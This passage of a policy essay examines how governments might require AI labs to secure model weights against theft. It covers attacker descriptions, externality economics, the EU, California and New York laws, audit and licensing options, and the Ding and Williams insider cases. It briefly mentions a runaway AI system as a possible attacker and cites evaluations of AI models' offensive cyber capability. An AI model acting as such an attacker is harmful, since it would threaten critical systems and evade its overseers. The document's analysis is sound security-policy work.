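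Models that anyone can download may have the same effect more slowly. In 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at cyber tasks, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It warns that these figures don't predict whether downloadable models will match the leading models' most recent jumps. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September, helped by cheap and capable open models. The agency stressed that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness.

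States still have advantages that a cheap model can't supply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none of the "elite" ones. Stealing a model by placing an agent in a job at a lab, or by tampering with a chip before delivery, also takes an organisation with people in the right places. So the sceptic is still largely right about the full range of SL5 operations, but increasingly wrong about attacks over a network.

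OpenAI already rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. AISI said its results supported this rating for both Astra models. A regulator could describe an attacker in much the same neutral terms, which would fit a foreign agency, a gang or a runaway AI system.

### Where the names still matter

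A rule about lab security can avoid naming countries at every level, including the top one. But the people who write it have to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, and to do that they need to know what particular intelligence services have recently done. The NRC has reviewed the threat with intelligence and police agencies since 1979, and CBEST was designed to use government intelligence from the start.

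They will also have to update the description often. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, an estimate of what attackers can do will go out of date much sooner than a list of who they are. The agency's response to the Zero Energy result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The NRC's arrangement helps because the commission can revise the restricted details without rewriting the rule.

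Labs also need intelligence about particular states for warnings. No security team can watch everything equally closely. If a foreign service has just broken into a company that makes cooling equipment, a lab that buys from that company should hear about it the same day, so it knows where to look first. But the lab shouldn't redesign its defences around one country's methods, because another country may work differently and a clever attacker can imitate someone else.

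When a rule relies on secret intelligence, most people can't check its basis. An agency that wanted stricter rules, or a bigger role for itself, could exaggerate a rival's abilities, and the public would see only a neutral paragraph about a very capable attacker. New Jersey and Illinois suggest a partial remedy. People outside the agency, with clearance and no stake in the answer, could compare the secret estimate with the published rule and say whether the estimate supports the rule.

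## Making lab security a matter of ordinary regulation

A neutral description of the attacker shows a lab what it should withstand but gives it no reason to pay for the protection. A regulator can give it that reason without mentioning national survival, because a stolen model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the lab. If a gang uses a stolen model to shut down hospital computers, patients suffer much of the harm, and the lab's managers have little reason to consider that harm when they set the security budget.

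### A theft that costs other people more

Some invented figures show how this leads a lab to spend too little. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of having its best model stolen, and that spending another $100 million a year on security would cut the chance to 5 percent.

| Illustration | Harm from one theft | Yearly benefit of the extra security | Yearly cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
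| Counting only the lab's losses | $1 billion | 5% of $1 billion = $50 million | $100 million | No |
| Counting everyone's losses | $5 billion | 5% of $5 billion = $250 million | $100 million | Yes |

The lab would spend $100 million to save itself $50 million, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will refuse. But if a theft would also cost other people $4 billion, a loss economists call an externality, the same spending prevents an average of $250 million of harm a year. The spending is worth its cost overall once other people's losses exceed $1 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on who the thief is or whether the country would survive the theft.

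Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real probabilities, and much of the outside harm may come from rare disasters that are hard to price. Part of the lab's own loss may also be someone else's gain, since customers would benefit if the thief only used the model to sell a cheaper chatbot. A regulator should therefore look mainly at harm to outsiders, such as cyberattacks. In the illustration, that harm would be enough by itself, since 5 percent of $4 billion is $200 million.

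Another objection is that labs don't need regulation to make them improve their security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND report, sets out this view before arguing against it. Labs want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several have published security commitments, and they have the money and skill to keep them. But the commitments aren't binding, and a lab that thinks its rivals are skimping on security has a reason to do the same. A rule for every lab reduces that pressure, though a lab could still fall behind foreign competitors who don't have to follow it.

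### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already bear on the theft of models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the bill that gave New York's law its current form.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
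|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| What they must secure | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased model weights, by whatever practices the company publishes | Same as California |
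| Against whom | Under the code, non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects | "Internal or external parties" | Same as California |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces |
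| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Timetable | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European duty is the broadest. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which is vague, but a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the article. Those that sign set a "security goal" describing the attackers they mean to keep out, then adopt measures to meet it, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every place that holds a copy. The code exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, which makes sense because a thief would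 gain little by stealing it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they secure their unreleased weights. A developer must then follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. This gives a company's promises legal force, but the company decides what to promise. For example, the law seems to allow Anthropic's decision to treat state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as out of scope.

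In the law, "unreleased model weights" probably means weights that the company hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use every day. The law uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to others. If "unreleased" covered only models that a lab hasn't launched yet, the word could be a loophole.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required a security protocol with protections against unauthorized access and let the attorney general read it without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised that version because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and so gave the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for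 Frontier AI Models* notes that the final act uses the same language as California's law on the published framework. Normal politics thus weakened the rule from a duty to have reasonable protection to a duty to describe one's protection and stick to the description.

The state laws still do well on the five questions. They name no enemy. They define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The causes they list include weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks, but not a rival country's gain in power. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, national security or their own cybersecurity, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

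The California and New York laws do a poor job of making labs report thefts. Both count stolen weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A lab that discovers a foreign agency has copied its best model therefore has nothing to report under that definition until somebody gets hurt, and by then the files may have been abroad for a year. The reporting deadlines, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, don't start until there is an incident to report. The European code is better because it requires labs to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days whether or not anyone has been hurt. Sparing labs embarrassment doesn't justify the gap in the American laws, since both states already exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

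The fines are small too. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives New York's as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The lab in the illustration saves a net $50 million a year by leaving out the extra security, so fines of this size wouldn't change its decision. A European fine might, because 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover is $600 million, and even a one-in-ten chance of paying that each year would outweigh the saving. This comparison somewhat understates the state penalties, because violations can add up and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. But the lab would face them only if it broke a rule, and under the state laws it can avoid that by promising less.

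Regulators also need staff to check compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI oversight office only in September 2026, as Spangler reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal in November, and on 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That is a reasonable start for receiving reports, but inspecting a data centre takes many more people.

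Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states, defends their approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can track. That is a good argument about what models can do, but it is weaker for file security, where deleting spare copies and requiring two people to approve a transfer were good advice in 2024 and still are. Disclosure also works best when readers can act on what they learn, and hardly anyone outside a lab can judge a redacted account of its security.

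### Lessons from hospitals, power grids and chemical plants

Other American industries have had binding security rules for decades, and Mitch and colleagues studied them for lessons. They say they reviewed seven regimes, but their overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified work by contractors, other sensitive defence information, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

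The study found that a working regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Regimes that neglected one of these had more security gaps. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators to enforce rules that cover more than a million organisations, and its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while incidents and complaints increased. The office that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some federal agencies used unapproved ones.

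From these cases Mitch and colleagues developed four models for AI labs.

| Model | How it would work | Security expected | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | Congress passes a law, and an agency in the Commerce Department sets and enforces the rules | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | A lab needs a certificate before government agencies can use its models | Medium | Medium |
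| Industry certification | A consortium of labs sets standards and publishes who meets them | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs choose their own practices, while agencies offer intelligence, testers and staff vetting | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to conclude which existing regimes produce the best security. They therefore can't say how much safer a lab would be under any of the four. They advise policymakers to choose according to how dangerous they think frontier AI could become, and consider strict government standards the natural choice for those who expect catastrophic harm.

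The mandatory model is the most relevant because only it would bind every high-risk lab. It sorts developers by the computing power they use for training. In the top tier, above 10^26 operations, a lab would have to submit a security plan for government approval, report break-ins and stolen data within 72 hours, and let testers from agencies such as the NSA try to break into its systems. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. At that rate, the lab in the illustration would lose its $50 million saving in eight days. The model would cap total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. The regulator could also halt training until the lab fixed a critical problem.

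Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow research, help foreign rivals who don't face them, and favour rich companies over small ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees already complain that security rules keep them out of defence contracts. Companies might also tick boxes instead of thinking about security, and officials might know too little to write good rules.

The warning about small firms matters less at the frontier, since training a frontier model already costs far more than most start-ups have. But it does apply to the lowest tier of the mandatory model, which covers every model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. Developers in this tier would have to register and meet baseline standards that could be roughly those of SL3. Read literally, this would require a student who built a language model at home to protect it against crime syndicates. The thresholds are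 only examples, but a legislature that copied them would create the pointless burden that critics of regulation expect. Leaving this tier out would not weaken protection against theft, because nobody needs to steal a model that weak.

### Telling labs what "secure" means

Inspectors need a standard, and in 2025 AI labs had no common one. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different mixes of sources, including an accountants' standard, international standards, RAND's security levels and a large catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

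NIST has been adapting its general guidance to AI. In 2024 it published advice on secure software development for companies that build generative models, including advice on protecting model weights from unauthorized access. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which are sets of security controls chosen from its catalogue and adjusted for particular uses of AI. One set is intended for developers. Widely accepted technical standards for AI security are reportedly still under development at NIST and elsewhere, according to a 2025 report by Mitch and colleagues.

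NIST can't fine anyone, but its documents become binding when a law or contract refers to them, as the Defense Department's contracts do. SB 53 already refers to national standards, though only weakly, by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate them into their frameworks. A finished NIST standard would therefore make it harder for a lab to keep its framework vague, even without a new law.

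Standards can specify methods or results. A prescriptive rule might require two people to approve every transfer of the weights. Such a rule is easy to check, but it can go out of date and may suit some sites badly. Requiring a fence, for example, makes little sense for a chemistry building in the middle of an open university campus. An outcome-based rule specifies which attackers the lab must keep out and lets the lab choose how. That gives engineers more freedom, but somebody has to judge whether the plan is good enough.

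The mandatory model prescribes a security baseline and adds required outcomes for the top tier, such as preventing "sophisticated nation-state actors" from copying or tampering with the weights. It does not name any country.

### Audits, licences and lawsuits

The cheapest way to enforce a standard is to let companies certify that they meet it, but this has a poor record. The health department relied mainly on self-assessment when its rules for medical records were new. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors certify themselves, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login, among other failings. Many of these contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. AI labs have more expertise than a small clinic, but they also have a stronger reason to hurry,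 which could lead them to neglect safeguards.

Independent audits are better, provided that the auditor is competent and doesn't depend on the client. Researchers who examined the scanning tools used to issue payment card certificates found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws got certified. In the second of the four models, the lab would choose its assessor from an approved list and could favour one known to be lenient, so it would be safer for the regulator to choose. An audit should also include an attempt to break in, like the tests that British and European supervisors require of banks, because a well-written security plan may not work.

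Licensing gives a regulator the most power because the regulator can act before any harm occurs. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it, so the operator can't save money by ignoring the rules. A lab that needed a licence to train its largest models would be in a similar position. But an official who can withhold a licence can also do so to punish a company for something unrelated, or can delay an application for months. An ordinary licensing law would therefore need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court. A later section covers the informal federal controls that some critics already call licensing.

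Liability would rely on courts instead of inspectors. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence. An owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. In the illustration, the extra security costs $100 million and the expected harm is $250 million, so a lab that refuses the security is negligent under this test. If the lab expected to pay for everyone's losses, it would buy the security without a regulator telling it to.

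Liability would work poorly for weight theft. Victims would have to prove that a particular stolen model caused their loss, even though the lab itself may not know about the theft and the thief may be in another country. A court may also hesitate to make a lab that was robbed pay for harm others cause with the stolen model. And a company can't pay damages greater than its worth, so its managers have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Liability therefore does least to deter the largest disasters, which matter most here. It would still be a useful supplement, particularly if insurers inspected a lab's defences before covering it.

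The best way to prevent theft by capable attackers is probably to combine an outcome-based standard, independent testing, and a regulator that can stop a lab's riskiest work until it fixes a serious flaw. This would cost more than disclosure and would need an agency with technical staff. But there are few frontier labs, so the agency wouldn't have to oversee anything like the million organisations that overwhelmed the health department.

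### When national security becomes a reason to deregulate

Some politicians who worry about China strongly support rules of this kind, but others use the same worry to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the opponents' position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

The clearest example is a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban didn't become law, but if it had, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have existed. Companies have used similar language, as when OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

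In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and also that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. Requiring companies to protect their models would address his concern about theft, but a general hostility to regulation would rule out such a requirement.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even as a national security policy, because it rests on three false assumptions.

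- A lead gained by deregulation will last. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months.
- Regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, as environmental standards did for car makers.
- Moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri replies that it spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and in the long run leads countries to deploy systems they can't control.

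The reply that leads do not last weakens the strategic case for protecting weights. If rivals catch up within months anyway, stealing a model saves them only those months. The case based on harm to outsiders still holds, because a gang that could never train such a model might still use a stolen one. The rapid spread of abilities weakens that case too, but only once an equally capable model is available to everyone.

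Abiri is too optimistic about how lab security rules would affect innovation. Much of the cited research concerns pollution, where a standard can push a company towards a better product. Customers are unlikely to prefer a chatbot because its engineers work in a secure room, and the strictest protections would certainly slow some research. It is better to admit this and argue that the protections are still worthwhile, as in the illustration.

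The article also covers AI regulation in general and doesn't show that the language of a race has blocked any particular rule on weight security. Such language can also help these rules. Aschenbrenner wanted to slow research down for the sake of security, and Arnold thought that talk of national security might win over lawmakers who dislike regulation. But emergency language is an unreliable way to build support for security rules. It persuades people that AI is important to the nation, but they may conclude either that labs should tighten security or that the government should leave labs alone. An argument from harm to outsiders avoids this problem because it supports protection and gives no reason to drop other safeguards.

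### Too slow, and silent about states

The most serious objection to ordinary regulation is that none of the three laws clearly requires a lab to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The American laws let the company decide how strong its security should be, and the European code requires protection against states only if the company expects them to attack. A lab could follow all three and still be at or just below SL3, where security reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

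*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how labs should protect the models they use internally, says that labs have strong incentives to do little and that there is no sign the government will compel them to do more. It proposes that labs voluntarily commit to stronger protection for internal models that are more dangerous than their public ones, such as versions without safeguards. At minimum, this protection would be roughly enough to stop a standard state operation. That would be a sensible first step, and labs could begin before any law passes. But it relies on voluntary promises, and the reason for regulating is that such promises are weak.

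History also supports the objection about speed. In 1965 a power failure cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the government recommended voluntary reliability measures. Some companies didn't follow them fully, but Congress didn't make the standards enforceable until 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The government went more than a decade without updating its cyber security guidance for chemical plants, and in 2023 the legal authority for the whole programme expired. AI is changing much faster than either industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate, they would double at least 12 times in the four years the NRC took to turn its 2003 orders into a rule.

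However, legislatures can act faster than this. California's lawmakers introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. It passed this quickly partly because it required so little of companies, and a bill requiring security against state attackers would meet more resistance. Mitch and colleagues point out that the White House could act without a new law, by using a policy memo and existing purchasing rules to make security a condition of federal contracts. Their example would require protection equivalent to SL5 for models that handle secret and top-secret data. A lab could avoid the requirement by giving up that business, so it wouldn't protect every frontier model, but the requirement could start soon.

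The law also doesn't have to change each time attackers improve. Congress could write the lasting duty into a statute and let an agency update the description of the attacker, as the NRC does. ARI criticises SB 53 for lacking such an arrangement. A California department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. ARI wants a federal agency with the power to set and enforce standards. The New York act has a section on rulemaking authority, so its new office may be able to move faster than California's department.

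A legal duty also has some support from Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA. She said in December 2026 that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Neither proposal requires suspending the law. They also complement each other, since it would be unfair to make a company defend itself against intelligence services while withholding what the government knows about them.

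The objection now applies only to the period before such a duty takes effect, since a good law passed in 2027 would do nothing about a theft in 2026. Legislators could at least set an early deadline for SL3 and a later one for the hardware that SL4 needs. Chip makers could then invest in the new features knowing that every large lab will have to buy them.

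## Screening staff without suspecting a nationality

A lab could meet every deadline for new hardware and still lose a model to one of its own staff. Peter Williams was a general manager at an American defence contractor that made hacking software for the US government and select allies. Over three years he stole eight components of that software and sold them to a Russian broker. This cost the contractor $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams is Australian, so neither a rule against hiring Russians nor a rule admitting only citizens of allied countries would have kept him out.

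Insider risk is the danger that people will misuse access their employer gave them. Insiders can bypass many technical defences because they need that access to do their jobs. Some steal for money, as Williams did. Others are coerced, perhaps because a foreign agency has threatened a relative, or act out of conviction, perhaps because they think a powerful model should belong to everyone. Unexplained wealth may expose someone who steals for money, but someone acting out of fear or conviction may show no sign. A lab therefore needs controls that work whatever the motive.

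### Rules for everyone and rules for some

Several controls treat all employees alike and don't require the lab to judge anyone's loyalty. The lab keeps logs, requires two-person approval and gives people access only to what their current job requires. When someone leaves, the lab closes their accounts, takes back its devices and checks what they copied in their last months.

Other controls apply to people before they have done anything. A lab can refuse to hire citizens of a certain country, investigate employees who have relatives or business there, or reserve jobs for people with a government security clearance. A clearance requirement also shuts out foreign researchers, even though it looks neutral, because American clearances normally go only to citizens. American law forbids most employers from choosing staff by national origin but makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance.

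Screening staff by nationality may do little to prevent theft, even if nationality predicts it. Suppose 2,000 employees can reach a lab's secrets, 400 of them are citizens of a rival country, and there is one thief among the 400 and one among the other 1,600. The rival's citizens are then four times as likely to be thieves. If the lab removes all 400, it loses 399 honest employees and still employs one of the thieves. The rival's intelligence service can also recruit from the remaining 1,600. Two-person approval makes theft harder for both thieves without anyone losing a job.

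### What Linwei Ding did

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the first indictment, from March 2024. Ding allegedly began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He is the engineer Aschenbrenner mentions, who used a notes app to get past Google's monitoring.

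About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent nearly five months in China meeting investors for the start-up, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there. In December 2023, according to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

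Ding took information about chips and the software that coordinates them, not model weights, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down. But there were warning signs, including a second job, a long stay abroad, a year of uploads to a personal account, and the use of his badge while he was on another continent. These would have been just as suspicious whatever his nationality. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, since he started copying the information three years after he joined.

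The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* announced seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026, after hearing that he had taken more than two thousand pages. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

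Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities,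 according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

### One theft, two offences

The two offences are in neighbouring sections of the same law, as set out in the US Code's *Economic espionage*. They cover the same acts, such as stealing, copying or sending a trade secret without permission, but differ in what the thief has to intend and in the penalties.

| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
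|---|---|---|
| Intent | The thief intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one | The thief intends the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner |
| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for a person, per count | $5 million | $250,000 |
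| Largest fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Neither section mentions the thief's nationality. An American who steals a secret for the French government commits economic espionage, and a Chinese citizen who steals one to get rich commits theft.

The ruling in Ding's case depended on this difference. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing power. They also said he meant to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls. Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he intended to give it any secrets. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former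 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested only that he came to have "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the remaining theft case as "serious but ordinary".

Chhabria had already said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He may have been right about the espionage charges, but prosecutors do pursue thefts from Google that involve no foreign country. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty to one count and received an 18-month sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

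A sentence of less than a year might not deter the next thief, but section 1832 also allows much longer ones. Williams got 87 months. His two counts were for ordinary trade-secret theft, even though the broker openly sold to the Russian government. His judge said that stealing from such a company "necessarily implicates national security". Courts can therefore consider how dangerous a theft was without prosecutors having to prove that the thief was working for a state.

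Section 1831 is still useful because someone who copied weights for a foreign army, with no thought of anyone's profit, might not have the economic intent that section 1832 requires. Prosecutors can also prove the espionage offence. In an earlier case, according to the US Department of Justice, a judge convicted a Chinese citizen named Zhang under both sections over secrets from two technology companies.

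### The China Initiative

From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department organised much of this work around China. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, including at universities. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, and pursued people with any affiliation in China rather than concentrating on espionage.

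Several of these prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. Chemistry World's *US chemist Feng Tao avoids prison sentence for hiding ties to China* reports that Tao avoided prison after a judge ruled that he had harmed neither his university nor his funding agency. An appeals court later overturned his conviction. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. This was an opinion piece by the editor of the *Science* journals, and failed prosecutions can't show how many thefts went undetected. Still, it is a poor result for four years of investigations. The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022.

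In 2023, Xie, Lin and colleagues described its effect on scientists of Chinese descent in *Caught in the crossfire*. They surveyed 1,304 of these scientists in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, according to *Reverse Brain Drain*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the paper.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Have considered leaving the United States | 61% |
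| Want to avoid applying for federal grants | 45% of those who have one |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent pointed to government investigations and 65 percent to anti-Asian hate and violence, so prosecutors were not the only cause of this fear. Without a matching survey from before 2018, nobody can tell how much the initiative added to it. People gave more specific reasons for avoiding grants. Of the 445 who wanted to avoid them, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

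Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and moved abroad. The number grew from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. The initiative can't explain the whole increase, because departures were already rising and China was investing heavily in science. But if it drove some of these scientists away, it sent expertise to the country it was meant to guard against, since 67 percent of those who left in 2021 went to China.

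*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a study of research output, has a better comparison group, although it concerns a different campaign. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking universities about scientists who hadn't disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China. The study compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China against 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries.

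After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison predicted, and citations of their papers fell by 10.1 percent. If the investigations had done no harm, the two groups should have changed in the same way. The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic. Scientists with Asian names had larger losses than the rest, but they made up only 28.5 percent of the group. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and some of their drop may reflect fewer readers in China. In 12 interviews, however, scientists described losing students and collaborators and avoiding new projects with China. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian American researchers.

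### From universities to labs

These percentages don't transfer to AI labs. Professors publish their work and depend on federal grants, while lab employees work for a company and must keep its secrets. Many of the academic investigations were about undisclosed ties, so their failure to find stolen secrets doesn't mean that a search at a lab would fail too. Ding's case shows that theft from AI companies does happen.

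Fear probably works the same way in AI labs. A scientist who thinks an error on a form could lead to prosecution avoids the form. An engineer who thinks a suspicious message from abroad could end a career may keep quiet about it, and the security team then loses one of its best warnings. Suspicion could also drive away a lot of talent. Students from China earned 17 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. If researchers from China leave a lab because it distrusts them, they take with them what they know about training models.

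### What labs and governments propose

Proposals for vetting staff differ mainly in whether they start from the job or the person. The SL5 Task Force starts from the job, grading staff by their access to the most capable models. Aschenbrenner and Arnold want government clearances for people who work on the most dangerous models. They have a point, because a government can check police and intelligence files that an employer can't see. But under current American rules, requiring clearances would exclude foreign researchers from that work, however trustworthy they were.

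In RAND's model of self-regulation with government help, agencies vet staff for the labs. They could do this without requiring citizenship, and pass on only specific concerns about individuals. The White House has also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. Facts about particular recruiters or front companies could make screening more precise, while a general warning about Chinese employees would make it less precise.

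### When a state threatens its own citizens

Some governments have more power over their own nationals than over anyone else. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Officials can visit an employee's parents or refuse to renew the employee's passport. An engineer from Norway doesn't normally face this pressure. A lab that ignored the difference for the sake of equal treatment would fail to protect the people most at risk. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 37 percent said they felt unsafe partly because the American or Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators.

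Nationality is only a rough guide to how easily someone could be threatened through relatives abroad. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. Asking about foreign ties is more accurate than asking about citizenship, but it still affects immigrants most, and having a relative abroad is no evidence of disloyalty. It therefore matters a great deal whether the lab uses the answer to protect the employee or to end their career.

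Three narrower measures would avoid a rule about nationality. They would work differently on someone like Ding, someone like Williams, and an employee under threat.

| Measure | Someone like Ding | Someone like Williams | An employee whose parents a state has threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular vetting of everyone in a sensitive job | Could reveal the second job and the travel | Could reveal the sudden wealth | Reveals little unless the employee speaks up |
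| Confidential support for staff under pressure | No effect | No effect | Offers the best chance of an early warning |
| A right to appeal | Doesn't prevent theft, but corrects mistakes | Doesn't prevent theft, but corrects mistakes | Makes it safer to come forward |

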